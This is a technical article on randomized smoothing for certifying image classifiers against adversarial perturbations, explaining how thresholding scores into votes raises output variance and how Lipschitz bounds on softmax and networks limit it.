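# Hard thresholds, output variance and robustness certificates from averaged scores

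## What does a robustness certificate promise, and where does the yes-or-no decision enter?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. It might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "yield", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can often make them return a wrong answer by changing the input so slightly that a person would not notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. This weakness has long been known, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, still describe modern classifiers as sensitive to small perturbations.

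A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee against such changes. For a given input, it gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change can alter the classifier's answer. Randomized smoothing, which works with almost any network, computes this radius by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and averaging the results. The network produces a continuous score for each class, but the procedure usually reduces the scores for each copy to a yes or no before averaging. Whether and when this rounding weakens the certificate is an open question.

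### From logits to a vote

A network with c classes ends by computing c real numbers, called logits. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale, so a simplex map turns them into scores, which are non-negative and sum to 1. The most common simplex map is softmax, which gives class k the score e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j), where z_k is the logit for class k. People often read these scores as probabilities, but a classifier is not guaranteed to be right 80% of the time when its top score is 0.8.

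The final answer is the class with the largest score, the "argmax". One can also write this step as a simplex map. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, define the hardmax as the map that gives 1 to the class with the largest logit and 0 to every other class. Its output is a list of numbers like the scores, but each entry is a vote of 0 or 1. With two classes, the hardmax is a threshold at 1/2.

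Suppose the logits for cat, fox and truck are 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0. Softmax gives scores of about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03, and the hardmax gives 1, 0, 0. If a small change to the picture lowers the cat logit by 0.1 and raises the fox logit by 0.1, the softmax scores for cat and fox each change by only about 0.05, but the hardmax output changes from 1, 0, 0 to 0, 1, 0.

A small change can flip an answer if the input already lies close to the border between two classes, or if the scores change rapidly with the input. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, trace the vulnerability to a scoring function with no bound on how much its output can change when the input changes a little. The most a function can change per unit of input change is its Lipschitz constant. High dimension makes the problem worse. A colour image of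 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and an attacker who nudges each one slightly in whichever direction favours the wrong class gets the sum of all those effects.

### Randomized smoothing, step by step

Early defences against adversarial examples mostly resisted the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones later. A certificate is meant to prevent this by guaranteeing that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ shorter than r, where g is the classifier, x the input and r the certified radius. Length usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

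The standard procedure comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts from any base classifier and builds a new, smoothed one, whose answer is whatever class the base classifier returns most often when the input carries random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To certify an input, one does the following:

1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the class with the most votes as the candidate.
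2. Run it on a much larger fresh batch (100,000) and count the votes for that candidate. The batch has to be fresh, since the draws that picked the winner would flatter it.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p₁, the candidate's true share of the votes over all possible noise. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, report the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p₁), with the bound standing in for p₁. Otherwise abstain.

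Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula assumes only that the candidate wins a share p₁ of the votes around x, and it covers the worst case among all base classifiers for which this is true. For two classes, the candidate loses the most votes when the classifier's border is a plane at right angles to the input's move δ. Its share then drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the move. The candidate keeps its majority as long as this share stays above 1/2, which happens when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p₁).

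If p₁ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. At a distance of 0.3, the worst classifier consistent with the evidence still gives the candidate about 75% of the votes. At 0.64, the candidate's share falls to exactly half and the guarantee stops. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.64 could shift one pixel value by 163 of the usual 255 levels, or a thousand of them by about 5 levels each.

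The argument doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so the method scales. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius is valid if only the vote shares are known. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier was correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images, and correct for 67% when nobody attacked it. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card.

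Seven years later, *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) still presents counting votes, with the same formula and confidence bound, as the standard approach. It calculates that certifying ImageNet's 50,000 test images at that speed would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

### The runner-up

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p₁) looks only at the top class, so it has to assume the worst about the rest: that every vote the winner did not get went to a single rival. With two classes this is true. With a thousand it may be far off. If p₂ is the runner-up's share, the two-class radius is

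(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The two-class radius is never smaller than the one-class radius, and it is strictly larger whenever p₂ is less than 1 − p₁, that is, when the remaining votes are spread over several classes. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.05, the two-class radius is 0.73 and the one-class radius is 0.64. The difference matters more when the winning class has no majority. With the same σ, p₁ = 0.45 and p₂ = 0.2, the one-class procedure abstains, while the two-class radius is still about 0.18.

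Heavy noise tends to produce this situation because it spreads out the votes. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, compared the two radii on a set of ImageNet images. They found no gap at σ = 0.25. At σ = 0.5, the two-class radius was 1.28 and the one-class radius was 0.59. At σ = 0.6, the one-class radius had shrunk to zero but the two-class radius had not. The direction makes sense, but the sizes may be unreliable, because the radius they list for σ = 0.25, 5.89, is several times larger than either formula can yield from 10,000 samples.

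The larger radius has a price. It needs confidence bounds that hold for several classes at once.

### What the radius leaves out

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network run once on the clean image.

The certificate also covers only one input and one way of measuring change. If an attacker changed every value in that 224-by-224 image by one level out of 255, nobody would see it, yet the change would have a Euclidean length of about 1.5, well outside a radius of 0.64. The answer might stay the same, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that rotating or shifting the picture usually falls outside the guarantee as well.

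Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their more basic complaint is that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, but does not show that the present answer is correct. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, with an average score of 0.75. Every input gets a certificate (with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5), yet the classifier is useless. An input that an attacker has already altered can also get a certificate, which then protects the wrong answer. They fear that users who hear "guaranteed" will end up with "security theater".

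This is a fair criticism of how people present certificates, but it doesn't refute the theorem. Cullen and colleagues accept that if the defender knows the attacker can only move an input by less than the certified radius, the altered input must get the same answer as the original. However, the defender rarely knows how far the attacker can move an input.

Each certificate also carries a risk, α, of being false. At α = 0.001, a batch of 10,000 certificates may contain up to ten false ones on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on certificates that avoid this risk because they involve no sampling, calls even this rate unsuitable where security is critical and objects that lowering it takes many more noisy copies. The second objection looks overstated. Cohen and colleagues varied α and found that the share of images they could certify was not very sensitive to it, so α can be made much smaller,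 though never zero.

Newer methods define the risk of a wrong certificate differently. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a test that needs little computation. They tune it so that wrong approvals stay rare on average over future inputs, but it gives no guarantee for any particular input. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, the test approved 56% of images with one network run per image, while ordinary smoothing certified 70% with 1,950 runs per image.

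An input without a certificate may still be safe, because the method is sound but incomplete. A certificate also does not ensure that the user gets an answer. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can sometimes push the top class down to barely half the votes. The true smoothed answer has not changed, but a procedure working from a finite sample can no longer determine which class leads, so it abstains.

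### Two cuts

The procedure makes a yes-or-no decision at two stages. First, the network computes scores for each of 100,000 noisy copies of an image, and a hardmax reduces each copy's scores to a vote. The procedure then averages the votes and picks the class with the largest average, which is a second hardmax. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues call this argmax of an average of argmaxes a detour. The task requires only the second hardmax, because the user wants a class.

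The first certified version of smoothing, by Lecuyer and colleagues, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network, averages the resulting scores for each class, and takes the argmax once, at the end, rather than for each noisy sample. They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much one record in a database can influence a published result. The guarantee gave smaller radii than the formula Cohen and colleagues proved for votes a year later, and the field adopted voting.

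Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, still used averaged scores, but only for training. They trained on adversarial examples against a smoothed classifier. The argmax made searching for these examples difficult, so they attacked the average of the scores instead. They based the certificate on votes, although the proof in their appendix covers any function with values between 0 and 1, including a score.

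In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) then called the two versions "soft smoothing" and "hard smoothing" and gave the same two-class formula for both. They added that no paper had yet studied the soft version as a certified defence, which seems to overlook the earlier work of Lecuyer and colleagues.

So the formula works with either kind of average, but the two averages differ, and so does the spread of the numbers that go into them. The table shows the mean and variance of those numbers for a single class, with the threshold at 1/2, over five noisy copies of each of two images. One image is close to the threshold and the other is far from it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

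| | Five noisy copies | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold, scores | 0.52, 0.48, 0.53, 0.49, 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.00044 |
| Near the threshold, votes | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Far from it, scores | 0.81, 0.77, 0.82, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.00044 |
| Far from it, votes | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two images' scores have the same variance. The hard threshold multiplies the first image's variance by more than 500, bringing it close to 1/4, the maximum for any output between 0 and 1. It reduces the second image's variance to zero.

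It also raises the mean in both cases, and the radius depends on the mean. If the second image's five copies were typical of all possible noise, its average score of 0.80 would support a one-class radius of 0.42 at σ = 0.5, while its votes, all for the same class, would support an unlimited radius.

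## Why does turning a score into a yes-or-no answer raise its variance?

A threshold can raise or lower the variance of an output, depending on where the scores fall, as the two images in the table above show. This matters for certificates because a more variable output takes more noisy copies to average accurately.

### The most an output can vary

Let X be the score for one class on a random noisy copy of a fixed input, and let p be its mean. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so X² is at most X. The variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. With E for the mean over the noise,

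Var(X) = E[X²] − p² ≤ E[X] − p² = p(1 − p).

This is the Bhatia–Davis inequality for outputs between 0 and 1. Its right-hand side is called the Bernoulli ceiling, after the Bernoulli variable, which takes only the values 0 and 1. The only inequality used in the proof is X² ≤ X, so the score's variance is below the ceiling by exactly E[X(1 − X)]. This gap is zero only if X is always 0 or 1. If the score stays near 0.5, the gap is almost 0.25, which is nearly the whole ceiling.

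Lim and McCann (2020) state the general inequality, which covers any range, in *Geometrical bounds for the variance and recentered moments*. A number that stays between m and M and has mean p has variance at most (M − p)(p − m), with equality only if it always equals m or M. A score that stays between 0.45 and 0.55 therefore has variance at most 0.0025, whatever its distribution.

Since p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², the largest variance for any mean is 1/4, at p = 1/2, and only an output that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time reaches it. This limit is usually named after Tiberiu Popoviciu, and Lim and McCann trace it to his 1935 work on the roots of polynomials. Audenaert (2009), in *Variance bounds, with an application to norm bounds for commutators*, credits Murthy and Sethi, who published it thirty years later.

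The ceiling applies to the full distribution of the noise, and a small sample may not be able to reach it. *The maximum variance of a finite dataset* (Ellis, 2025) gives the example of five numbers between 0 and 1 with mean 0.1, where the ceiling is 0.09 but the true maximum is 0.04. Five yes-or-no votes can only average 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, so at least one of the numbers must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the variance is highest with four zeros and one 0.5. The gap shrinks as the sample grows and is negligible at the 100,000 copies of a typical certificate.

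### A vote has a different mean

A vote Y is always 0 or 1, so it has the largest variance possible for a variable between 0 and 1 with the same mean. If q is the probability that the score exceeds the threshold, the vote has mean q and variance q(1 − q). This maximum depends on q rather than the score's mean p, and the two can be far apart.

Instead of cutting the score at 1/2, one could round it by tossing a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability X. The result would still have mean p, and because it is 0 or 1, its variance would be p(1 − p). *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a paper on measuring how unsure a classifier is, splits this variance into Var(X), the variation in the coin's bias, and E[X(1 − X)], the randomness of the toss itself. Rounding by coin toss therefore adds E[X(1 − X)] to the variance of the score. This is exactly the shortfall from the proof above,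 and it is never negative, so this kind of rounding can never lower the variance.

With a threshold, the score fully determines the vote, without a random toss, and the mean moves from p for the score to q for the vote. The maximum possible variance rises if the mean moves towards 1/2 and falls if it moves towards 0 or 1, possibly to below the score's original variance.

### The example at one half

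Delattre, Araujo and colleagues show how thresholding can raise variance, using a score with mean 1/2 and a small variance. They threshold it at 1/2 and conclude that the yes-or-no answer has variance 1/4, the largest possible.

A score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55 has a variance of 0.1²/12, or about 0.00083, because the variance of a uniform variable is its squared width divided by 12. A yes-or-no vote with a threshold of 1/2 is yes half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The threshold therefore raises the variance 300-fold. For a uniform score of width w centred on 1/2, the factor is 3/w², which grows without limit as w shrinks. A score spread over 0.499 to 0.501 has a variance of about 0.0000003, but the variance of its vote is still 0.25.

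The vote can still vary much more than the score when the score isn't centred exactly on the threshold. If the first score shifts up by 0.01, so that it runs from 0.46 to 0.56, 60% of its distribution lies above the threshold and the vote's variance is 0.24. With a shift of 0.04, the vote's variance is 0.09, still more than 100 times the score's. With a shift of 0.05, the whole distribution lies above the threshold and the vote stops varying.

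The example must also assume that the score is above 1/2 half the time, which a mean of 1/2 does not imply. Suppose the score is 0.51 with probability 0.98 and 0.01 with probability 0.02. Its mean is 0.98 × 0.51 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.5, and its variance is 0.0049. The vote is 1 with probability 0.98, so its variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196, which is four times the score's variance but less than a tenth of 1/4.

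The proof by Delattre and colleagues makes an extra assumption, that the score's distribution is symmetric around 0.5. The result only needs the score to exceed 1/2 with probability 1/2, which is possible even if the distribution is lopsided. Symmetry doesn't guarantee this condition, because a score that always equals 0.5 is symmetric but never exceeds the threshold, so its vote is always 0.

The missing condition affects the figure of 1/4, but not the direction of the change. *Clustering and Expected Seat-Share for District Maps*, a 2019 paper on electoral maps, proves a lower bound on the probability that a variable X between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold, given its mean and its variance V. When the mean and the threshold are both 1/2, the bound is 2V. Applying the same argument to 1 − X shows that X also falls below the threshold with probability at least 2V. So q lies between 2V and 1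 − 2V, and the vote's variance is at least 2V(1 − 2V). Since V is never more than 1/4, this is never less than V. If the mean score is exactly 1/2, thresholding the score at 1/2 therefore raises the variance, unless the score was constant or was already 0 or 1 with equal probability.

### How a cut can steady an output

When the mean is not 1/2, thresholding can reduce the variance. For example, a score uniformly distributed between 0.6 and 1 has variance 0.16/12, or about 0.013. Its votes are all 1, so their variance is zero.

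A hard threshold can reduce variance even when some scores fall on the wrong side of it. Suppose the score is 1 with probability 0.5, 0.55 with probability 0.49 and 0.45 with probability 0.01, so that only the 0.45 scores fall on the wrong side. The score's variance is 0.051 and the vote's is 0.0099, about a fifth as much.

An exact rule comes from splitting the score's variance at the threshold. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) do this in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, where they use it to bound the cost of acting on imperfect probabilities. Let d be the difference between the average score above the threshold and the average score below it. Then

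Var(X) = q(1 − q)d² + W,

where W is the variance that remains within the two sides, weighted by how often the score falls on each.

Thresholding sets W to zero in this sum, because all scores on one side become the same number, and replaces d with 1, because the two sides are now a full unit apart. This leaves q(1 − q), the variance of the vote. Thresholding therefore raises the variance if W is smaller than q(1 − q)(1 − d²) and lowers it if W is larger.

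| Score | Share above 1/2 | Variance between sides | Variance within sides | Total for the score | Variance of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.00063 | 0.00021 | 0.00083 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 (98%) or 0.01 (2%) | 0.98 | 0.0049 | 0 | 0.0049 | 0.0196 |
| 1 (50%), 0.55 (49%) or 0.45 (1%) | 0.99 | 0.0011 | 0.0501 | 0.0512 | 0.0099 |
| Uniform from 0.6 to 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0 |

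In the first row, the average score is 0.525 above the threshold and 0.475 below it, so d is 0.05. Thresholding increases this difference to 1, which multiplies the variance between the two sides by 400. The total variance rises by a factor of only 300 because a quarter of the original variance was within the sides, and thresholding removes it. In general, the factor cannot exceed 1/d². The second row reaches this limit because scores don't vary within either side. Its d is 0.5, so the variance rises fourfold.

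Under this rule, the vote's variance depends only on q, the share of probability above the threshold. The scores' original variance and their distance from the threshold matter only through their effect on q. This follows from the hard threshold's jump between no and yes. Softmax has no such jump, and Delattre and colleagues note that it cannot amplify the variance of the logits it receives.

### How near is near?

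Bühlmann and Yu (2002) described the same effect in *Analyzing Bagging*. Bagging refits a predictor on many resampled versions of its dataset and averages the results. Their explanation of why it helps begins with the sentence "Hard decisions create instability". The randomness in their case comes from the choice of training data, not from noise on one input, but the algebra of thresholding is the same.

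The paper's simplest example takes the average of n data points and reports whether it falls below a threshold. As n grows, the variance of the average goes to zero, but the variance of the yes-or-no answer may not. If the threshold stays c standard errors from the true mean, the answer's variance tends to Φ(c)(1 − Φ(c)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This limit is 0.25 at c = 0, 0.13 at c = 1, 0.02 at c = 2 and 0.001 at c = 3.

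So "near the threshold" means near in units of the score's own standard deviation. Consider a roughly normal score with standard deviation 0.01 (variance 0.0001) and a threshold of 0.5. If the score's mean is 0.51, one standard deviation above the threshold, the vote's variance is about 1,300 times the score's. The two variances are equal when the mean is about 3.7 standard deviations from the threshold, at 0.537 on the upper side. Thresholding therefore raises the variance only when the mean is between about 0.463 and 0.537. For a score with a larger standard deviation, this range is wider, but the variance increases by a smaller factor within it.

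The guarantee is much weaker if the scores are not assumed to be normally distributed. By Chebyshev's inequality, which *Clustering and Expected Seat-Share for District Maps* applies to the same problem, a score with variance V whose mean exceeds the threshold by m falls on the wrong side with probability at most V/m². For a mean of 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0001, that bound is 0.0011. A distribution with rare, extreme scores could therefore still give a vote ten times the variance of the score, even with the mean 30 standard deviations from the threshold. The vote's variance would be only about 0.001, but a high mean and a low variance do not by themselves rule out a large relative increase.

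Bühlmann and Yu also soften the cut by averaging over resampled datasets. When the threshold equals the true mean, where the answer is least stable, averaging turns the 0-or-1 answer into a number spread evenly between 0 and 1 and reduces its variance from 1/4 to 1/12. The benefit shrinks as the threshold moves away from the mean, and beyond about 2.3 standard errors the hard cut has the lower mean squared error, which counts bias as well as variance. The same averaging reduced variance only marginally for the building block of a regression method called MARS, a function with a kink but no jump. This is good evidence that the instability comes from the jump rather than from nonlinearity in general.

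### More than two classes

With c classes, we can add up the variances of the c scores, as *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* does for its own measures. Each variance is at most p_k(1 − p_k), where p_k is the mean score of class k, so the total is at most 1 − Σ p_k². The total reaches this bound only when the scores are votes, each either 0 or 1. The largest possible total is 1 − 1/c, which occurs when every class wins equally often. This is 1/2 for two classes, since each contributes 1/4, and 2/3 for three.

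Lim and McCann prove a more general result about distributions in a space of given dimension whose points lie at most √2 apart. The variance is largest exactly when the probability is split equally among the corners of a regular simplex with edges of length √2, which is an equilateral triangle in two dimensions and a regular tetrahedron in three. The votes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are the corners of such a triangle, since each pair is √2 apart.

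The amplification can be just as severe as with two classes. Suppose the scores for three classes are always 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and noise randomly determines which class gets the 0.34. The total variance of the votes is then 2/3, which is 10,000 times the scores' total variance of 0.000067.

The hardmax compares a class's score with its strongest rival's, not with a fixed threshold of 1/2. Suppose a class's score varies between 0.48 and 0.52 across noisy copies of the input, while a thousand rivals share the rest evenly. The class wins on every copy, so its vote has zero variance. With a threshold at 1/2, its vote could have a variance of 1/4, the maximum for a yes-or-no output.

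## How can a small perturbation bring a decision to maximal variance?

The variance of a vote depends on how often noise carries the score across the threshold, which depends on how the score responds to changes in the input. In the simplest case, the score is roughly linear around the input, with slope L in the steepest direction. Noise then changes the score by L times the noise's component in that direction. For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this component is normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The score is therefore normal with mean 1/2 + m, where m is the margin, and standard deviation s = Lσ. The vote is 1 with probability Φ(m/s), so its variance is Φ(m/s)(1 − Φ(m/s)).

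Take σ = 0.5 and L = 0.04, so that s = 0.02, and let the margin be 0.05. The score averages 0.55, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the threshold. The class wins 99.4% of the votes, and the vote's variance is 0.006. The score's variance is s², or 0.0004. (A normal variable can leave the range from 0 to 1, but here it would have to stray more than 22 standard deviations from its mean.)

### Random noise and deliberate shifts

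Random noise makes this score vary without changing its mean, whereas an attacker's deliberate shift of the input moves the mean and adds no variance. A shift of length r in the worst direction lowers the margin by Lr.

| Length of shift | Margin | Share of votes | Variance of the vote | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 99.4% | 0.006 | 0.0004 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.13 | 0.0004 |
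| 1.25 | 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.6% | 0.006 | 0.0004 |

A shift of length m/L, here 1.25, brings the mean score to the threshold, where the noise splits the votes evenly and their variance is 1/4. A longer shift lowers the variance again, because most votes then go to the other class.

On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194, more than 150 times the length of this shift. Yet the shift moves the score by 0.05, while the noise typically moves it by only about 0.02, because the noise spreads over 150,528 directions and only one of them affects the score. The attacker puts the whole shift into that direction. If this steepest direction involves all pixel values equally, the shift changes each of them by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

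The distance m/L is also the one-class radius computed from this input's votes, since σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/s)) = σm/s = m/L. So the certificate covers every shift shorter than 1.25, but it doesn't usefully limit the variance. A shift of 0.75, well inside the radius, raises the vote's variance more than 20-fold. An attacker can use such shifts to cause the abstentions that Cohen and colleagues described.

### When the noise shrinks

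Reducing the noise brings the score's variance, L²σ², toward zero, but it doesn't reduce the vote's variance when the input lies exactly on the boundary. In that case m is 0, so the vote is 1 with probability Φ(0) = 1/2 and its variance is 1/4 for every positive σ. The variance drops to zero only when there is no noise.

| σ | Variance of the score | Vote, m = 0 | Vote, m = 0.002 | Vote, m = 0.05 |
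|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.25 | 0.248 | 0.006 |
| 0.05 | 0.000004 | 0.25 | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.00000004 | 0.25 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

As the noise level σ shrinks, the vote's variance at any fixed input away from the boundary goes to zero, eventually faster than the score's. Reducing the noise therefore narrows the band of inputs with unstable votes, but it does not lower the vote variance at its peak. Every input within a distance σ of the boundary has a vote variance of at least 0.13, whatever σ is. Reducing the noise also does not stop an attacker from reaching the boundary, because the distance m/L does not depend on σ.

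Real scores are curved, but any smooth score with a non-zero slope is approximately linear under weak enough noise, so the variance still tends to 1/4. The limit can be lower in other cases. If the score peaks at exactly 1/2, noise never carries it above the threshold and the vote does not vary. If the boundary has a right-angled corner at the input and the class occupies a quarter of the surrounding region, the variance tends to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

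### A limit on the score's variance

For a score that is not linear, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality replaces the exact formula with an upper limit. If f is a differentiable function and δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, then

Var(f(x + δ)) ≤ σ² E[‖∇f(x + δ)‖²].

Here ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each input value, and its length is the slope in the steepest direction. If that slope never exceeds L, the variance is at most σ²L². Delattre, Araujo and colleagues use this bound to explain why a lower Lipschitz constant should make the average score easier to estimate.

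*Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives a short proof for σ = 1. The proof mixes two independent noise vectors g and g′ into g_t = tg + √(1 − t²)g′, which has the same distribution as g for every t between 0 and 1. At t = 0, g_t is independent of g, so f(g) and f(g_t) have zero covariance. At t = 1, g_t equals g, so the covariance is the variance of f(g). As t increases, the covariance grows at a rate equal to the average inner product of the gradients of f at g and g_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rate is at most the average squared length of the gradient. Since t runs from 0 to 1, the total growth, which is the variance of f(g), has the same upper bound.

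The number of input values does not appear in the inequality, as *Lecture Notes on "Random Matrices"* (2020) also stresses. A cruder argument, that the noise changes the score by at most L times its own length, only limits the variance to L²σ²d for an input of d values. In the example above, with d = 150,528, this limit is about 60, which is useless because the variance never exceeds 1/4. The Poincaré limit is 0.0004, exactly the score's variance. Linear functions always reach the Poincaré limit, and *Information Geometry of smooth densities on the Gaussian space* (2020) uses one to show that no smaller constant would work.

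A limit on the slope also makes extreme scores rare. Bandeira and colleagues prove that, under noise of standard deviation σ, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2exp(−t²/(2σ²L²)). By Chebyshev's inequality, the earlier example of a score with mean 0.8 and variance 0.0001 could still fall below 1/2 with probability 0.0011. If σL is 0.01, that probability is at most 2exp(−450), which is effectively zero. A small slope therefore also keeps the vote stable, provided that the mean score is many multiples of σL from the threshold. At the threshold, t is 0 and the formula gives a useless bound of 2.

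### Why the limit fails for votes

The Poincaré inequality does not apply to a vote, because it requires a differentiable function and a vote jumps at its boundary. Bandeira and colleagues note that the inequality extends to Lipschitz functions, which may have kinks, but a function with a jump is not Lipschitz. A vote has a gradient of zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it has no gradient, so using the inequality anyway would give a variance of zero when the true variance can be 1/4.

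The corollary of Delattre, Araujo and colleagues does not cover votes, because it assumes a finite Lipschitz constant, which votes lack. They apply it to classifiers because classifiers are differentiable almost everywhere, but that condition is not sufficient, since votes satisfy it too.

Suppose we replace the jump with a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope k as the score passes 1/2. The ramp's output has Lipschitz constant kL with respect to the input, so its variance is at most k²s², or 0.0004k² in the example. This limit is 0.04 for a slope of 10, 0.25 for a slope of 25 and 4 for a slope of 100. For slopes above 25, it is weaker than the limit of 1/4 that holds for any output between 0 and 1, and it goes to infinity as the ramp approaches a jump.

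### From logits to scores

A similar rule covers functions applied to an output that already varies, such as the softmax that turns logits into scores. If a function h has Lipschitz constant K, it multiplies variance by at most K². To prove this, let X′ be an independent copy of X. The variance of any variable is half the average squared difference between two independent copies, so

Var(h(X)) = ½E[(h(X) − h(X′))²] ≤ ½K²E[(X − X′)²] = K²Var(X).

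The noise need not be Gaussian, and the same proof works for a list of logits or scores if one adds up their variances. A hard threshold has no finite K because the ratio of the difference in votes to the difference in scores grows without limit as scores on opposite sides of the threshold get closer. For example, scores of 0.4999 and 0.5001 differ by 0.0002, but their votes differ by 1, which is 5,000 times as much.

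Softmax's Lipschitz constant is 1/2. Researchers long took it to be 1, and even that value means that softmax cannot raise the total variance. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) lists nine papers that assumed 1 and one that reported 1/4. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues, 2025) proved that the constant is at most 1/2 for Euclidean length. Nair then extended the result to a family of other length measures and proved that no smaller constant is valid.

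The upper limit of 1/2 could have been derived earlier. *Let's Make Block Coordinate Descent Converge Faster* (2017), an optimization paper, quotes an older inequality by Böhning about the matrix of softmax's derivatives, and the limit follows from it in one step. Böhning's inequality came up in work on logistic regression, and researchers who assumed a constant of 1 apparently did not make the connection.

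*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) derives the constant from Popoviciu's variance inequality, which also limits a vote's variance to 1/4. Suppose the logits move a small step in a direction v, a list of numbers whose squares sum to 1. Softmax's response along v equals the variance of an entry drawn at random from v, with the current scores as the probabilities. Any two entries of v differ by at most √2, so Popoviciu's inequality limits this variance to (√2)²/4 = 1/2.

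Softmax approaches this limit when two classes share nearly all the probability equally, which is also where votes are least stable. Softmax is flatter elsewhere. Yudin and colleagues show that its local Lipschitz constant is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the top score. This bound is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and about 0.02 when p = 0.99.

Softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the total variance of its outputs is at most a quarter of the total variance of the logits. Dividing the logits by a temperature t first changes the constant to 1/(2t) and the largest possible variance factor to 1/(4t²). When t is below 0.5, this factor exceeds 1, so softmax can amplify variance.

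The table shows this for an input on the boundary between two classes. The two logits have equal means and move in opposite directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.04. At t = 1, each score then has a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier example. The actual factor is the total variance of the two scores divided by the total variance of the two logits.

| Temperature | Lipschitz constant | Largest possible factor | Actual factor | Variance of one score |
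|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 19 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 2,500 | 126 | 0.20 |
| Votes | none | no limit | 156 | 0.25 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the scores are continuous and have a finite Lipschitz constant, but their variance is 80% of the variance of the votes. Replacing the hard threshold with a smooth function therefore helps only if the function changes slowly over the range in which the logits vary.

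### Training with noise

The slope of the scores also depends on the network that produces the logits. Lipschitz constants multiply when one function feeds into another, as Luo and colleagues show, so a steep network can offset a gentle softmax. Training on noisy images seems to flatten the network. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants at different levels of training noise for ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, and LiResNet, which is designed to keep its Lipschitz constant low. The table's Lσ columns show each estimate multiplied by the training noise, which is the limit on the score's standard deviation when smoothing uses the same noise.

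| Training noise σ | ResNet-110, estimated L | Lσ | LiResNet, estimated L | Lσ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 235 | – | 22 | – |
| 0.12 | 27 | 3.2 | 11 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 6.3 | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 9.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | – | – |

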